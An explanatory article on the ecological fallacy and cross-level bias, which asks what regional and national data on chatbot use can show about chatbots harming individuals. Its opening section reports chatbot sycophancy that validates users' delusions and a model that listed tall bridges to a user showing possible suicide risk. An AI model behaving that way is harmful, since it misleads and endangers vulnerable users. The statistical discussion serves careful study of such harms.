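# What population-level data on AI use can and cannot show about chatbots harming individuals

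## What the question is and which levels it crosses

Population-level data on AI use describe groups of people, for example by giving the share of a state's adults who use a chatbot or a country's depression rate from year to year. Researchers, journalists and regulators compare these figures to argue that chatbots do or do not damage people's mental health. In the simplest case, if regions with more chatbot users have more mental illness, they infer that chatbots mislead vulnerable users. If those regions have less mental illness, they infer that what chatbots tell vulnerable people cannot be doing them much harm.

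Both arguments also appear in looser forms. News4JAX's *How AI could be adding to the growing issue of mental illness* (2026), a Florida television report, cites a 25% worldwide increase in mental health problems alongside the spread of AI and suggests that AI could be adding to it. The report gives no dates for the increase, so viewers cannot tell whether it began before most people had heard of chatbots. The opposing argument often relies on a lack of visible cases. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients in his clinic after reading news about "AI psychosis", a press label for psychotic symptoms that appear alongside chatbot use, but the wave did not come. Torous concludes only that AI very rarely sets off psychosis in people with no history of it. The number of patients coming to a clinic cannot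 show whether chatbots reply safely to people with delusions.

### Sycophancy and the four levels

The dispute centres on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a user writes that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the office kitchen, and that she now knows they are plotting to have her fired. A sycophantic reply would praise her for trusting her instincts and agree that the silence fits a plot. A better reply would take her unease seriously, mention that people fall silent for many reasons, and ask what else she has noticed.

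In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) trace this tendency to training. Developers have people score sample replies, then adjust the model to produce more replies like those that score well. People like to hear that they are right, so replies that validate them score well, whether or not the validation helps them in the long run.

Sycophancy is only one model-level failure. Such failures are harmful patterns in what a model says, as distinct from how much people use it or what happens to them. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a message from someone who had just lost a job and wanted to know about tall bridges in New York. The model expressed sympathy and named several bridges. Its reply contained no flattery, but it missed a possible warning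 of suicide.

The lowest of four levels is what the model says. An evaluator can study it by reading replies, without knowing what any user did afterwards. The next level up is the conversation, in which the user's messages and the model's replies influence each other. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations, with one copy of a small OpenAI model playing a more or less paranoid user and another copy playing the chatbot. Paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. The experiment is better evidence that such a loop can form than that it forms often or in people, because both speakers were software and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of them paranoia-reinforcing.

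The next level is the person, who has a history, a sleep pattern, friends or a lack of them, and perhaps a diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusional thinking develops when a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with chatbot traits such as sycophancy. If they are right, the same reply can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. The last level is the population, where data on individuals are combined into figures such as a percentage of users or a rate of illness. These figures don't preserve the words of the conversations or any record of which person was which.

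### Two inferences

Epidemiologists study whether one factor, called the exposure, affects a condition, called the outcome. In the regional argument, the exposure is weekly chatbot use and the outcome is mental illness. A study whose exposure was contact with a sycophantic version of a model would address a different question.

Concluding from the regional pattern that chatbots mislead people requires two inferences, either of which can be wrong even if the other is right. The first, from groups to individuals, is that if illness is more common where chatbot use is more common, individual users must be more likely to be ill. The second, from use to model behaviour, is that if using a chatbot harms people, it must be saying harmful things to them.

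Even if the inference from groups to individuals holds, and chatbot use does make users fall ill more often, the model may still have behaved well. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that even where AI does seem to have set off new symptoms, the people affected were often overusing it, staying up all night and isolating themselves, and that these habits can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. Someone could lose a week's sleep using a chatbot that never flattered him. A product that keeps people awake for a week can fairly be called harmful whatever its replies contain, but the remedy would be to limit hours of use, and retraining the model to disagree more often might not help him.

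Suppose instead that transcripts and experiments have shown that whenever a chatbot harms its users, sycophancy is the cause. A finding that chatbot use harms people would then be good evidence of sycophancy. But regional data showing more mental illness where chatbot use is higher would still not establish that use harms people, because the people falling ill in the high-use regions might be the ones who never use a chatbot.

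### Kinds of aggregate data

Epidemiologists call a study "ecologic" when it compares groups but lacks data linking exposure to outcome within each group. Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, sorts such studies by whether they group people by place, time, or both.

The most common design compares places, and data on AI use by place now exist. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, estimates the share of working-age people in each US county who actively use AI tools. The share is 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. Among the states, Maryland ranks first at 36.3%, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Anyone could compare these figures with local rates of psychiatric diagnosis.

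The overlay would be subject to confounding, the distortion that arises when exposed and unexposed people or groups differ in other causes of the outcome. Misra and colleagues find that AI use is more than three times as high in the counties with the largest share of 18-to-24-year-olds as in those with the smallest. If young adults are also more prone to anxiety, counties with more of them will have more AI use and more anxiety even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports that income per head largely accounts for how use varies around the world, and Morgenstern warns that countries also differ in how they classify and detect disease. A rich country may record more mental illness simply because it has more psychiatrists to diagnose it.

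Where Microsoft could observe few users, the statistical model of Misra and colleagues bases its county estimate largely on neighbouring counties, the county's age structure and how urban it is. Almost all of the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, population 635, comes from these sources. A researcher who correlated such estimates with depression would in part be correlating depression with age and city life. Misra and colleagues caution against reading the estimates as causal claims.

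In a trend study, researchers follow one population over time. They would need a series like the one in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), which reports that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. They would also want to measure incidence, the number of new cases in a population over a period, because a count of everyone currently ill includes people who fell ill before chatbots existed. Even incidence does not show whether chatbot use or distress came first in any one person, and either can lead to the other. Morgenstern adds two difficulties specific to trend studies. Doctors change their diagnostic criteria, which by itself changes the rates. The delay between exposure and illness is also often unknown, so an analyst who tries several delays and keeps the one with the strongest correlation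 can easily be misled.

Mixed designs compare changes across places. Morgenstern's example is a study of 83 British towns that compared changes in the hardness of drinking water between 1948 and 1964 with changes in deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Among middle-aged men, deaths rose less in towns whose water became harder than in towns whose water became softer. Researchers could similarly check whether distress rose faster in counties where chatbot use rose faster. This is an improvement because lasting differences between counties, such as a chronic shortage of doctors, largely cancel out, though anything that changed along with use, such as an influx of students, can still distort the result.

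Other totals are counted from conversations. A company searches its own chats for signs of trouble and publishes a percentage, as OpenAI did with the figure of 0.07% of weekly users that Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) quote in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. These counts come from much closer to the model than county-level data does, but a sign of mania in a user's message doesn't show how the chatbot replied.

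### Surveys of individuals

People often use "population data" for large surveys of individuals too. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults in which the odds of a positive anxiety screen were 52% higher among those who put health questions to AI tools than among those who did not. For depression, the odds were 46% higher. The researchers recorded AI use and symptoms for the same people, so the result is an individual-level correlation and requires no inference from groups to individuals. The same is true of *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, the 50-state survey by Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) from which News4JAX took its figure for depression. This doesn't depend on sample size. A survey of 200 people would also avoid that inference, but drawing conclusions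 about individuals from a comparison of two countries would require it, even if each had a billion inhabitants.

Such surveys are subject to confounding, as maps are. Anxious people have more reason than others to ask about their symptoms, and the University of Florida says the findings do not show that AI use causes anxiety or depression. Such surveys also can't show how a model behaved, because knowing that a respondent asked a chatbot about chest pains is not enough to know what it replied.

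### Why people fall back on totals

Companies hold the chat logs that would answer the question directly, and most are out of researchers' reach. Mills Rodrigo reports that academic researchers have relied in part on the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects conversations from people who had delusional episodes with a chatbot. Two of the resulting analyses cover nearly 400,000 messages, but from only 19 people. People send in their logs because something went wrong, so researchers cannot use these logs to calculate how often that happens.

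Health records are a larger source but rarely mention chatbots. Danish psychiatrists searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, and Futurism reports that 181 of the notes mentioned a chatbot, fewer than one in 55,000. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the search, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the team found only a small fraction of cases, because it could find only what clinicians had written down. Bergson and colleagues, who ran a similar search at a medical centre in Tennessee, recommend that clinicians routinely ask about AI use.

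Morgenstern points out that researchers can link state or county totals from registries, surveys and the census quickly and at low cost. Some questions are also about groups rather than individuals. A legislator who wants to know whether a helmet law has reduced motorcycle deaths in a state needs the state's death rate. Similarly, someone asking whether California's new law on companion chatbots has changed the suicide rate there needs the state's suicide rate. Confounding is still a danger in both cases, but neither question requires a conclusion about which individuals benefited.

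### Two invented regions

The regional argument is about individuals, and a small invented example isolates its difficulty. In Region A, 30% of residents use a chatbot weekly and 8.6% are severely distressed. In Region B, 60% use one and 5.2% are severely distressed. Per 1,000 residents, the totals are these:

| | Distressed | Not distressed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, weekly users | ? | ? | 300 |
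| Region A, others | ? | ? | 700 |
| **Region A, total** | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |
| Region B, weekly users | ? | ? | 600 |
| Region B, others | ? | ? | 400 |
| **Region B, total** | 52 | 948 | 1,000 |

Region B has twice the use and about two-fifths less distress. Whether chatbots are good for the people who use them depends on the entries with question marks: how many of Region A's 86 distressed residents are among its 300 weekly users, and how many of Region B's 52 are among its 600. Without those counts, we can't tell whether weekly users in these regions are better off than their neighbours, worse off, or much the same, so the totals don't support a claim that chatbots are good for people. Morgenstern credits the sociologist W. S. Robinson with the first mathematical account of how far a pattern between groups can differ from the pattern among their members.

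## Robinson's 1950 demonstration and what it proved

The two-region table has gaps because the invented data give only totals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson chose two questions for which the US government had counted the inner entries as well. The 1930 census recorded race, birthplace and literacy for some 97 million people aged ten and over. Robinson could therefore calculate each correlation both across persons and across places, and check whether the correlation across places could substitute for the one across persons.

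Sociologists in Robinson's day regularly correlated percentages for city districts, counties or states to learn about individuals, such as how women voted, who became delinquent and who had many children. Robinson lists more than a dozen such studies. He says the researchers used group figures only because they had none on individuals, and they made the substitution without saying so.

### Race, birthplace and literacy

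A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Robinson obtained these:

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The individual correlation between race and illiteracy was low, even though the illiteracy rates differed widely. In the census, 16.3% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of white people. But most Black people could read, and about three in five illiterate people were white, so race was a poor guide to whether a given person could read. Yet across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are large groups of states, the percentage of Black residents predicted the percentage of illiterate residents almost perfectly.

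With foreign birth even the sign changes. Among individuals, 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the country. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. A researcher who had only the state percentages might well have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. (In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the correlation across states should have been −0.46. The sign stays the same.)

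Robinson does not explain the reversal, but the usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. In a hypothetical example, two states each have an illiteracy rate of 10% among immigrants. In the first, immigrants are 20% of the population and 2% of natives are illiterate, so the state's rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. In the second, immigrants are 2% of the population and 8% of natives are illiterate, so the rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 8% = 8.0%. Immigrants are more likely than natives to be illiterate in both states, but the state with ten times the share of immigrants has less than half the illiteracy rate because its natives are more literate.

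AI use is high in cities and in counties with young populations. If those places happened to have less severe distress for some other reason, a map would likewise make chatbots look protective, even if users in every area were worse off than non-users there.

### Margins and cells

Robinson traces the mismatch to the numbers that go into each correlation. The group-level correlation depends only on the totals in the margins of each region's table. In his table for New England, 76,000 of 6,702,000 people were Black and 244,000 were illiterate, which puts the region's point on the graph at 1.1% and 3.6%. The individual correlation also depends on the table's cells, such as the number of people who were both Black and illiterate.

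Of the 76,000 Black people counted in New England, 4,000 were illiterate. Black illiteracy there could have been anything from 0% to 100% without changing the table's margins or moving the region's point, as long as the number of illiterate white people changed to compensate. The cells of every area's table can vary to some extent in this way, so a great many individual correlations fit any one group-level correlation. Robinson therefore concluded that "there need be no correspondence" between the two. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* restates the argument for medicine, where the margins are the disease rate and the share of people exposed, and the cells include the numbers of exposed and unexposed people who fell ill.

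The chatbot example from the previous section works the same way. Here are two ways to fill in its missing counts, both of which match the totals:

| | Distressed weekly users | Distressed others | Total distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users worse off: Region A | 30 of 300 (10%) | 56 of 700 (8%) | 86 |
| Users worse off: Region B | 36 of 600 (6%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 52 |
| Users better off: Region A | 9 of 300 (3%) | 77 of 700 (11%) | 86 |
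| Users better off: Region B | 12 of 600 (2%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 52 |

In the upper half, distress is two percentage points more common among weekly users than among other residents of the same region, while in the lower half it is eight points less common. Choosing between the halves requires either data on individuals or an assumption about how distress varies among them.

### Robinson's formula

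The margins argument establishes that the two correlations can differ. Robinson also gives an equation for how they are related, which brings in a third correlation, the one among people who live in the same area:

r_e = [r − √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_w] / (η_X · η_Y)

- X and Y are the two properties, such as being foreign-born and being illiterate.
- r is the total individual correlation, calculated across everyone without regard to where they live.
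- r_e is the group-level correlation, with larger areas counting for more.
- r_w is the average individual correlation within areas, again with larger areas counting for more.
- η_X and η_Y (the Greek letter eta) measure how far each property clusters by area. If every area has the same percentage of illiterate people, η_Y is 0. If every area is either wholly literate or wholly illiterate, it is 1.

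Robinson left out the derivation to save space and offered to post it to any reader who sent a stamped envelope. It is short. Covariance, the raw measure of how two properties vary together, splits exactly into a part between areas and a part within them. Dividing through by the overall spread of X and Y gives

r = η_X · η_Y · r_e + √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_w

and solving for r_e gives Robinson's version. (Strictly, r_w must come from pooling everyone's deviations from their own area's average, which can differ a little from the plain weighted average that he describes.)

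The second form is easier to read because it splits the individual correlation into a part between areas and a part within them, weighted by how clustered people are. The between-area part dominates when people are sharply sorted by area. If every area contains much the same mixture, as is likelier for something as widespread as chatbot use, nearly all of the individual correlation comes from differences among people in the same area, and group data contain no information about those differences.

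In 1939 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike published an example that shows the equation in its simplest form. He invented scores for people in twelve city districts on two traits, intelligence and the number of rooms per person at home. *The ecologocal fallacy* [sic], an online reworking of his data, gives a correlation of exactly 0 within every district, 0.45 among all the individuals together, and 0.91 between the district averages. Because the within-district correlation, r_w, is zero, the last term drops out, leaving r_e = r / (η_X · η_Y). The two clustering measures, η_X and η_Y, multiply to about one half, so averaging by district roughly doubles the correlation.

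*Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a county-level study of infant mortality, gives a more extreme example with sixteen invented people in four groups. Within each group, people who score higher on A score lower on B, but groups with a higher average on A also have a higher average on B. The correlation between the group averages is 0.998. Across the sixteen individuals, the opposing tendencies nearly cancel, and the correlation is −0.07.

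### Why larger areas give larger correlations

Both of Robinson's group-level correlations are further from zero when he groups the same people into nine divisions instead of 48 states. Researchers had already noticed this pattern; Robinson cites a 1934 paper by Gehlke and Biehl on census tracts.

Robinson explains this with the equation. Merging states averages out some of the differences between them, so η_X and η_Y fall, and dividing by a smaller number makes the group-level correlation larger. Merging also puts more varied people inside each area, which raises r_w and lowers the group-level correlation. He judged the first effect considerably stronger.

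The correlation strengthens when states are merged into divisions mainly because real divisions join neighbouring states with similar schools, incomes and histories. The oddities of single states average out, while regional differences remain. If states were merged at random, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the correlation would on average stay about the same. In the same way, chatbot use and distress might correlate weakly by county and strongly by state, so a strong correlation across large regions is not evidence that chatbots have a strong effect on anyone.

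### How far the proof reaches

Robinson concluded that group-level correlations cannot validly substitute for individual ones. He accepted that the two could be equal in theory, but thought the necessary conditions were so rare in practice that researchers should assume the correlations are "almost certainly not equal". He hoped his paper would prevent "the future computation of meaningless correlations" and encourage the study of data on individuals.

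The margins argument shows that one cannot infer an individual correlation from a group-level one. Robinson's case that the two practically never agree is weaker. By his equation, a positive individual correlation can equal the group-level one only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the correlation in the whole population. He held that this never happens, whatever the two properties are, because people in the same area are more alike. His own data on immigrants are a counterexample. The correlation between divisions was negative, so the correlation within divisions had to be larger than 0.118 for the correlation in the whole population to be 0.118. Exact agreement would still be a coincidence, but Robinson had not shown that it was impossible.

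A mismatch between correlations does not always mean that group data mislead. According to *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity*, the statistician Leo Goodman proposed that regression can, under appropriate conditions, recover what correlation cannot. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, whereas a regression estimates the line itself. Suppose that 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people had been illiterate in every state. The states would then lie exactly on a line, with a correlation of 1, while the individual-level correlation in the national table would still be 0.203. The line would give both rates correctly, passing through 2.7% for a state with no Black residents and 16.3% for a state with only Black residents, even though the gap between the correlations means the state data would clearly fail Robinson's test.

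Whether group data can support conclusions about individuals depends on whether the rates for each kind of person stay the same as the make-up of the area changes. In the immigrant example they did not, because natives were more literate where immigrants were numerous. A researcher who uses group data on chatbots needs a reason to believe that the rates do stay the same, and the group data alone rarely provide one.

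Robinson's remedy, to correlate the properties of individuals, can also fall short. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, extends Robinson's point to variation within a person, using an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes because they are more practised, but any one person who speeds up makes more. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. The correlation between speed and errors was −0.70 across typists on a single occasion, but around 0.3 within each typist across occasions. Likewise, a survey might find that heavy chatbot users are more depressed than light users without showing whether a given user feels worse in the weeks when she uses a chatbot more.

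### The history of the term

The word "fallacy" does not appear in Robinson's paper, although later writers often credit him with the phrase "ecological fallacy". Kurz traces the phrase to a 1958 article by the sociologist Hanan Selvin on Émile Durkheim's *Suicide*. Durkheim had found more suicides in mainly Protestant areas than in mainly Catholic ones. This does not show that Protestants were more likely to kill themselves, because the extra deaths could have been among the Catholics who lived in the Protestant areas. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, says that scholars have used the adjective "ecological" since the late 1800s for measurements of an environment, such as an area, rather than of the people in it.

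The worry that group-level correlations can mislead about individuals also predates Robinson. Thorndike used the word "fallacy" in the title of a 1939 paper. King traces the worry back to William Ogburn and Inez Goltra, who in 1919 wanted to know how newly enfranchised women in Portland, Oregon, had voted. The ballot was secret, so they correlated each precinct's percentage of women voters with its percentage of "no" votes in referendums. They saw that the result could mislead them, because men in the precincts with many women voters might have cast the "no" votes.

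Robinson's paper made the problem famous. According to King, many social scientists then gave up on group data, and so on questions that surveys could no longer answer, such as who had voted for the Nazi party. Others looked for a valid method of ecological inference. King thinks Robinson was right that none existed in 1950, but does not think this makes group data useless, since some questions are about groups.

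This caution has since become a habit in some fields. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* finds that "ecological fallacy" now seems to be shorthand for doubt about any area-level measure. Many papers list the fallacy among their limitations even when they model the health of individuals and so do not commit it.

### Segregation laws and the opposite fallacy

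Robinson used states only to group people and did not consider what the states themselves did. In 1930, Jim Crow laws segregated schools by race in some states. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the same census in *Revisiting Robinson*, using a multilevel model, which estimates the influence of personal characteristics and the surrounding area together. They modeled the odds that a person was illiterate based on whether the person was native-born white, foreign-born white or Black, and whether the state had Jim Crow education laws.

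States differed substantially in illiteracy even after the model accounted for who lived in them. Accounting for the state also considerably weakened the individual association between illiteracy and race or birthplace. According to Harvard Medical School's summary, states with legal segregation had higher illiteracy among both white and Black people, and the effect was stronger for Black people.

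Robinson's tables also show that the relation between race and literacy varied by region. In the Middle Atlantic division, 3.7% of Black people and 3.5% of white people were illiterate. He printed tables for only four of the nine divisions, but subtracting those from the national totals gives the rates for the other five, which include the whole South. There, 19.2% of Black people and 2.9% of white people were illiterate. The individual correlation of 0.203 is correct for the country as a whole, but treating it as a fixed relation between race and literacy would have been badly wrong for Pennsylvania, which is in the Middle Atlantic division.

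Subramanian and colleagues call this the individualistic fallacy, which means explaining what happens to individuals by their own characteristics and ignoring the conditions they live under. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes an accompanying belief, "individualistic primacy", that associations among individuals are inherently more accurate about causes than associations among groups. Confounding can distort correlations among individuals as much as correlations among groups.

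The reanalysis also has limits. States with segregated schools were poorer and more rural, so a comparison of states could attribute to the laws some of the illiteracy that poverty caused. And the researchers could fit their model only because the census had counted literate and illiterate people by race within each state. Someone comparing county chatbot use with county rates of distress does not have the equivalent counts of distress among users and non-users.

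The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted by Harvard Medical School, thinks readers of Robinson went too far in concluding that only individual-level data make sense. His example is the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace received a larger share of the vote in regions with a higher percentage of Black residents. Surveys after the election found that Black people were less likely than others to have voted for Wallace, so other voters must have been more likely to choose him when they lived in areas with many Black residents. Inferring Black support for Wallace from the regional pattern would have been an ecological fallacy, but survey data analyzed without regard to where respondents lived would not have shown the effect of local conditions on white voters, which the regional pattern did reveal.

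Chatbots could similarly affect people who never use them. If heavy users withdraw from their friends, those friends may become lonelier, and this would happen to more people in towns where chatbot use is more common. Comparing users with non-users in the same town would then understate the harm, because some of the non-users would be harmed too.

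## How grouping people distorts a correlation

Suppose chatbot users are in fact worse off in both regions. In Region A, 8% of non-users and 10% of weekly users are severely distressed. In Region B, 4% of non-users and 6% of weekly users are. Suppose also that chatbots cause this difference, so weekly use adds two percentage points to anyone's risk of severe distress in either region.

A researcher with only the totals sees 8.6% distress in the region where 30% of people use a chatbot and 5.2% in the region where 60% do. Distress falls by 3.4 percentage points as the share of users rises by 0.3. A straight line through these two results, extended from no users to all users, falls by 3.4 / 0.3 = 11.3 points. The regional comparison therefore implies that using a chatbot makes a person 11.3 points less likely to be distressed, when it actually makes them 2 points more likely. Nothing in the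 totals looks wrong, because the distress rates implied by the line, 12.0% for non-users and 0.7% for users, are both believable.

Epidemiologists use the term "cross-level bias" for the difference between an association estimated from group data and the individual association that the researcher wants to know. *Ecologic Studies Revisited* (Wakefield, 2007) traces it to variation within areas that group data cannot show. It can arise in several ways, four of which matter for chatbots.

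### Confounding by group

In the example, non-users in Region A are twice as likely to be distressed as non-users in Region B, perhaps because Region A has lost its main employer. Region A also happens to have fewer chatbot users, so comparing the regions means attributing this whole background difference to chatbots. The background rates differ by 4 points and the shares of users differ by 0.3, which gives −4 / 0.3 = −13.3. Adding the true effect of +2 gives −11.3.

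A survey of individuals that ignored region would also be wrong, but its error would be about one-eleventh that of the regional comparison. With 1,000 people in each region, 66 of the 900 users (7.3%) and 72 of the 1,100 non-users (6.5%) are distressed. The difference is +0.8 percentage points, below the true 2 because two-thirds of the users live in Region B, where distress is less common among both users and non-users. The error is −1.2 points in the survey and −13.3 in the regional comparison.

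### The magnification factor

Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, shows where the eleven comes from. The derivation needs three versions of the difference between users and non-users:

- b_w is the average difference within regions, here 2 points.
- b_c is the crude difference when everyone is pooled, here 0.8 points.
- b_e is the slope of the line through the regional totals, here −11.3 points.

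Each of these is a covariance divided by a variance of exposure. As in Robinson's equation, the total covariance C_T splits into a part within regions, C_W, and a part between them, C_B. The total variance of exposure among individuals, V_T, splits into V_W and V_B in the same way. So

b_c = (C_W + C_B) / V_T = b_w · (V_W / V_T) + b_e · (V_B / V_T)

The crude difference is therefore a weighted average of the other two. Replacing V_W with V_T − V_B and rearranging gives

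b_e − b_w = (b_c − b_w) · (V_T / V_B)

The error in the regional comparison equals the error in a survey that ignores region, multiplied by V_T / V_B. This ratio, which Webster calls the magnification factor, is the total exposure variance among individuals divided by the exposure variance between groups. Grouping discards the variation in exposure among people who live in the same place but keeps the confounding between places, which is divided by a much smaller variance when the slope is calculated.

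When people are either exposed or not, the total variance in exposure is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share exposed. Across the two regions p is 0.45, so V_T is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Each region's share is 0.15 from the average, so V_B is 0.15² = 0.0225. The factor is 0.2475 / 0.0225 = 11, and −1.21 × 11 is −13.3, as expected.

Anyone with regional totals can calculate the factor, which depends only on the shares of users and the population sizes, but they can't calculate the error from those totals. In the rival set of counts, where users are 8 points *less* distressed than their neighbours, the factor is also 11 and the regional slope is again −11.3, but the crude difference is −8.3, the survey error is only −0.3, and the regional error is −3.3. We can still use the factor to check how fragile a result is. If chatbots had no effect, confounding of about one percentage point among individuals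 would be enough to create the whole regional slope.

Some researchers only want to know whether users are more often distressed, whatever the reason. Their target is the crude difference of +0.8, which makes the cross-level bias −12.1, or ten times the survey error. According to Webster, the political scientist Gary King treats the crude difference as the target, whereas epidemiologists regard it as already biased because it is not adjusted for group.

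Comparing regions with similar levels of chatbot use reduces the error in a survey but can increase the error in a regional comparison. Suppose that 40% of people in Region B use a chatbot instead of 60%, with every rate of distress unchanged. The survey error shrinks from −1.2 to −0.4 points, but the factor rises from 11 to 91, and the regional error grows from −13.3 to −40 points. The line now implies that −18% of users are distressed, which a careful researcher would notice is impossible. In Webster's own example, a true difference of 20 percentage points comes out as 220. Impossible results like these are useful warnings, but the original figures for Regions A and B show that a badly wrong result can also look plausible.

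At the other extreme, the factor is 1 when everyone in a group has the same exposure. There is then no variance within groups, V_T equals V_B, and the regional comparison is in effect a comparison of individuals. This would be the case if a company gave all its users in one country one version of a model and those in another country a different version, and a researcher compared the two sets of users. Grouping would add no confounding, but the comparison could still be confounded by other differences between the countries. Webster advises designing group studies with exposure as uniform as possible within groups and as different as possible between them. Most public data on AI use are measures of the form "percentage exposed", which Webster warns tend to make the factor as large as it can be.

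### The factor for real AI use

Real places differ less in AI use than Regions A and B do. Microsoft's county estimates put use at 32.9% in metropolitan areas and 16.2% in rural ones. If six in seven people live in metropolitan areas, roughly the national proportion, overall use is 30.5% and the total variance is 0.212. The variance between the two groups is (6/7) × (1/7) × 0.167² = 0.0034. Dividing the total variance by this gives a magnification factor of about 62.

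Among states, Maryland has the highest share of users, at 36.3%, and the national average is 30.5%, so the factor for states must be at least (1 − 0.305) / (0.363 − 0.305), or about 12. It could be that low only if every state had either Maryland's share of users or none. A standard deviation of four percentage points between states would be more realistic, and would make the factor about 130. At that factor, confounding of a tenth of a percentage point, too small to notice in a survey, would shift the comparison of states by 13 points.

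Trends over time distort the correlation even more. For the quarter in which worldwide use rose from 16.3% to 17.8%, treating the start and end as two equal groups gives a factor of about 2,500. If a hard winter raised the rate of distress by 0.1 points over the same months, the trend would imply that using AI raises a person's risk by 0.1 / 0.015 = 6.7 points. Comparing countries gives a smaller factor than comparing American states, because AI use varies more between countries. But countries also differ more in income and psychiatric care, so the factor multiplies more confounding.

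Other causes can distort the correlation even if each is weak. In *A Critique of Ecological Studies*, Wakefield (2001) considers an exposure that has no effect on a disease but has a correlation of 0.25 with each of four unmeasured causes of that disease. If each cause multiplies risk by only 1.2 per unit, the exposure also appears to multiply risk by 1.2. In studies of chatbot use, youth, income, education and city life could easily be four such causes.

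### Effects that differ between groups

Cross-level bias can also arise when background rates are identical everywhere. Suppose 4% of non-users are distressed in both Region C and Region D. In Region C, 50% of residents use a chatbot, and use adds 1 point to their risk. In Region D, 40% use one, and it adds 5 points, perhaps because more of them live alone and nobody notices when a conversation goes badly. Overall distress is 4.5% in Region C and 6.0% in Region D. The region with more users has less distress, and the slope is −1.5 / 0.1 = −15 points, so chatbot use appears protective even though it harms users in both regions.

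This example is a scaled-down version of one from Webster, whose equation also covers it. With equal populations, the crude difference is 2.78 points, and the average difference within regions, weighted by the variance of exposure in each, is 2.96 points. In survey data, that gap of 0.18 points would hardly count as an error, but here it is multiplied by the factor of 99 and becomes 18 points.

There is good reason to expect such differences with chatbots. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that delusions develop when an already vulnerable person uses a sycophantic model. If so, the average effect of use in a region depends on how many vulnerable people live there and whether they are the ones using chatbots. Adjusting for each region's background rate of illness would not help in this example, because those rates are already equal.

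### Curved dose-response relations

Most people who use a chatbot do so briefly, and a few use one for most of the day. Suppose chatbot use has no effect below four hours a day but raises the risk of severe distress from 5% to 25% above that. In Region E, everyone uses a chatbot for two hours a day, and 5% are distressed. In Region F, nine people in ten never use one, and one in ten uses one for eight hours a day. Region F's average use is 0.8 hours, less than half of Region E's, but its rate of distress is higher, at 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%.

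Background risk and the relation between hours and harm are the same in both regions. The regional comparison fails only because that relation is not a straight line, a problem statisticians call pure specification bias. If the relation were a straight line, a group's average risk would equal the risk of a person with average exposure. When it curves upwards, the group's average risk is higher than that person's, by an amount that depends on how unequally exposure is spread. A table of average hours does not show the eight-hour users, who account for all the harm.

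For a smoother curve, on which each extra hour multiplies risk by the same amount, Webster gives an approximation:

b_e ≈ b + (b² / 2) · cov(X, σ²) / var(X)

Here b is the true effect of an hour on the logarithm of risk, X is a region's average use, and σ² is the variance of use within the region. Suppose that each hour multiplies risk by 1.65, so that b is 0.5, and that σ² rises by 1 for every hour added to the average. The last term is then 0.125, and regional data would imply that each hour multiplies risk by 1.87. They would exaggerate the harm because regions with more use also have more extreme users. In Regions E and F, the extreme users are where average use is low, so regional data understate the harm. The bias disappears if the variance is unrelated to the average.

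Recording use as yes or no doesn't remove the problem, even though any two points lie on a straight line. "Weekly user" covers both someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays and someone who talks to a chatbot all night. The effect of being a weekly user will therefore differ between regions with different proportions of the two, which produces the bias seen in Regions C and D.

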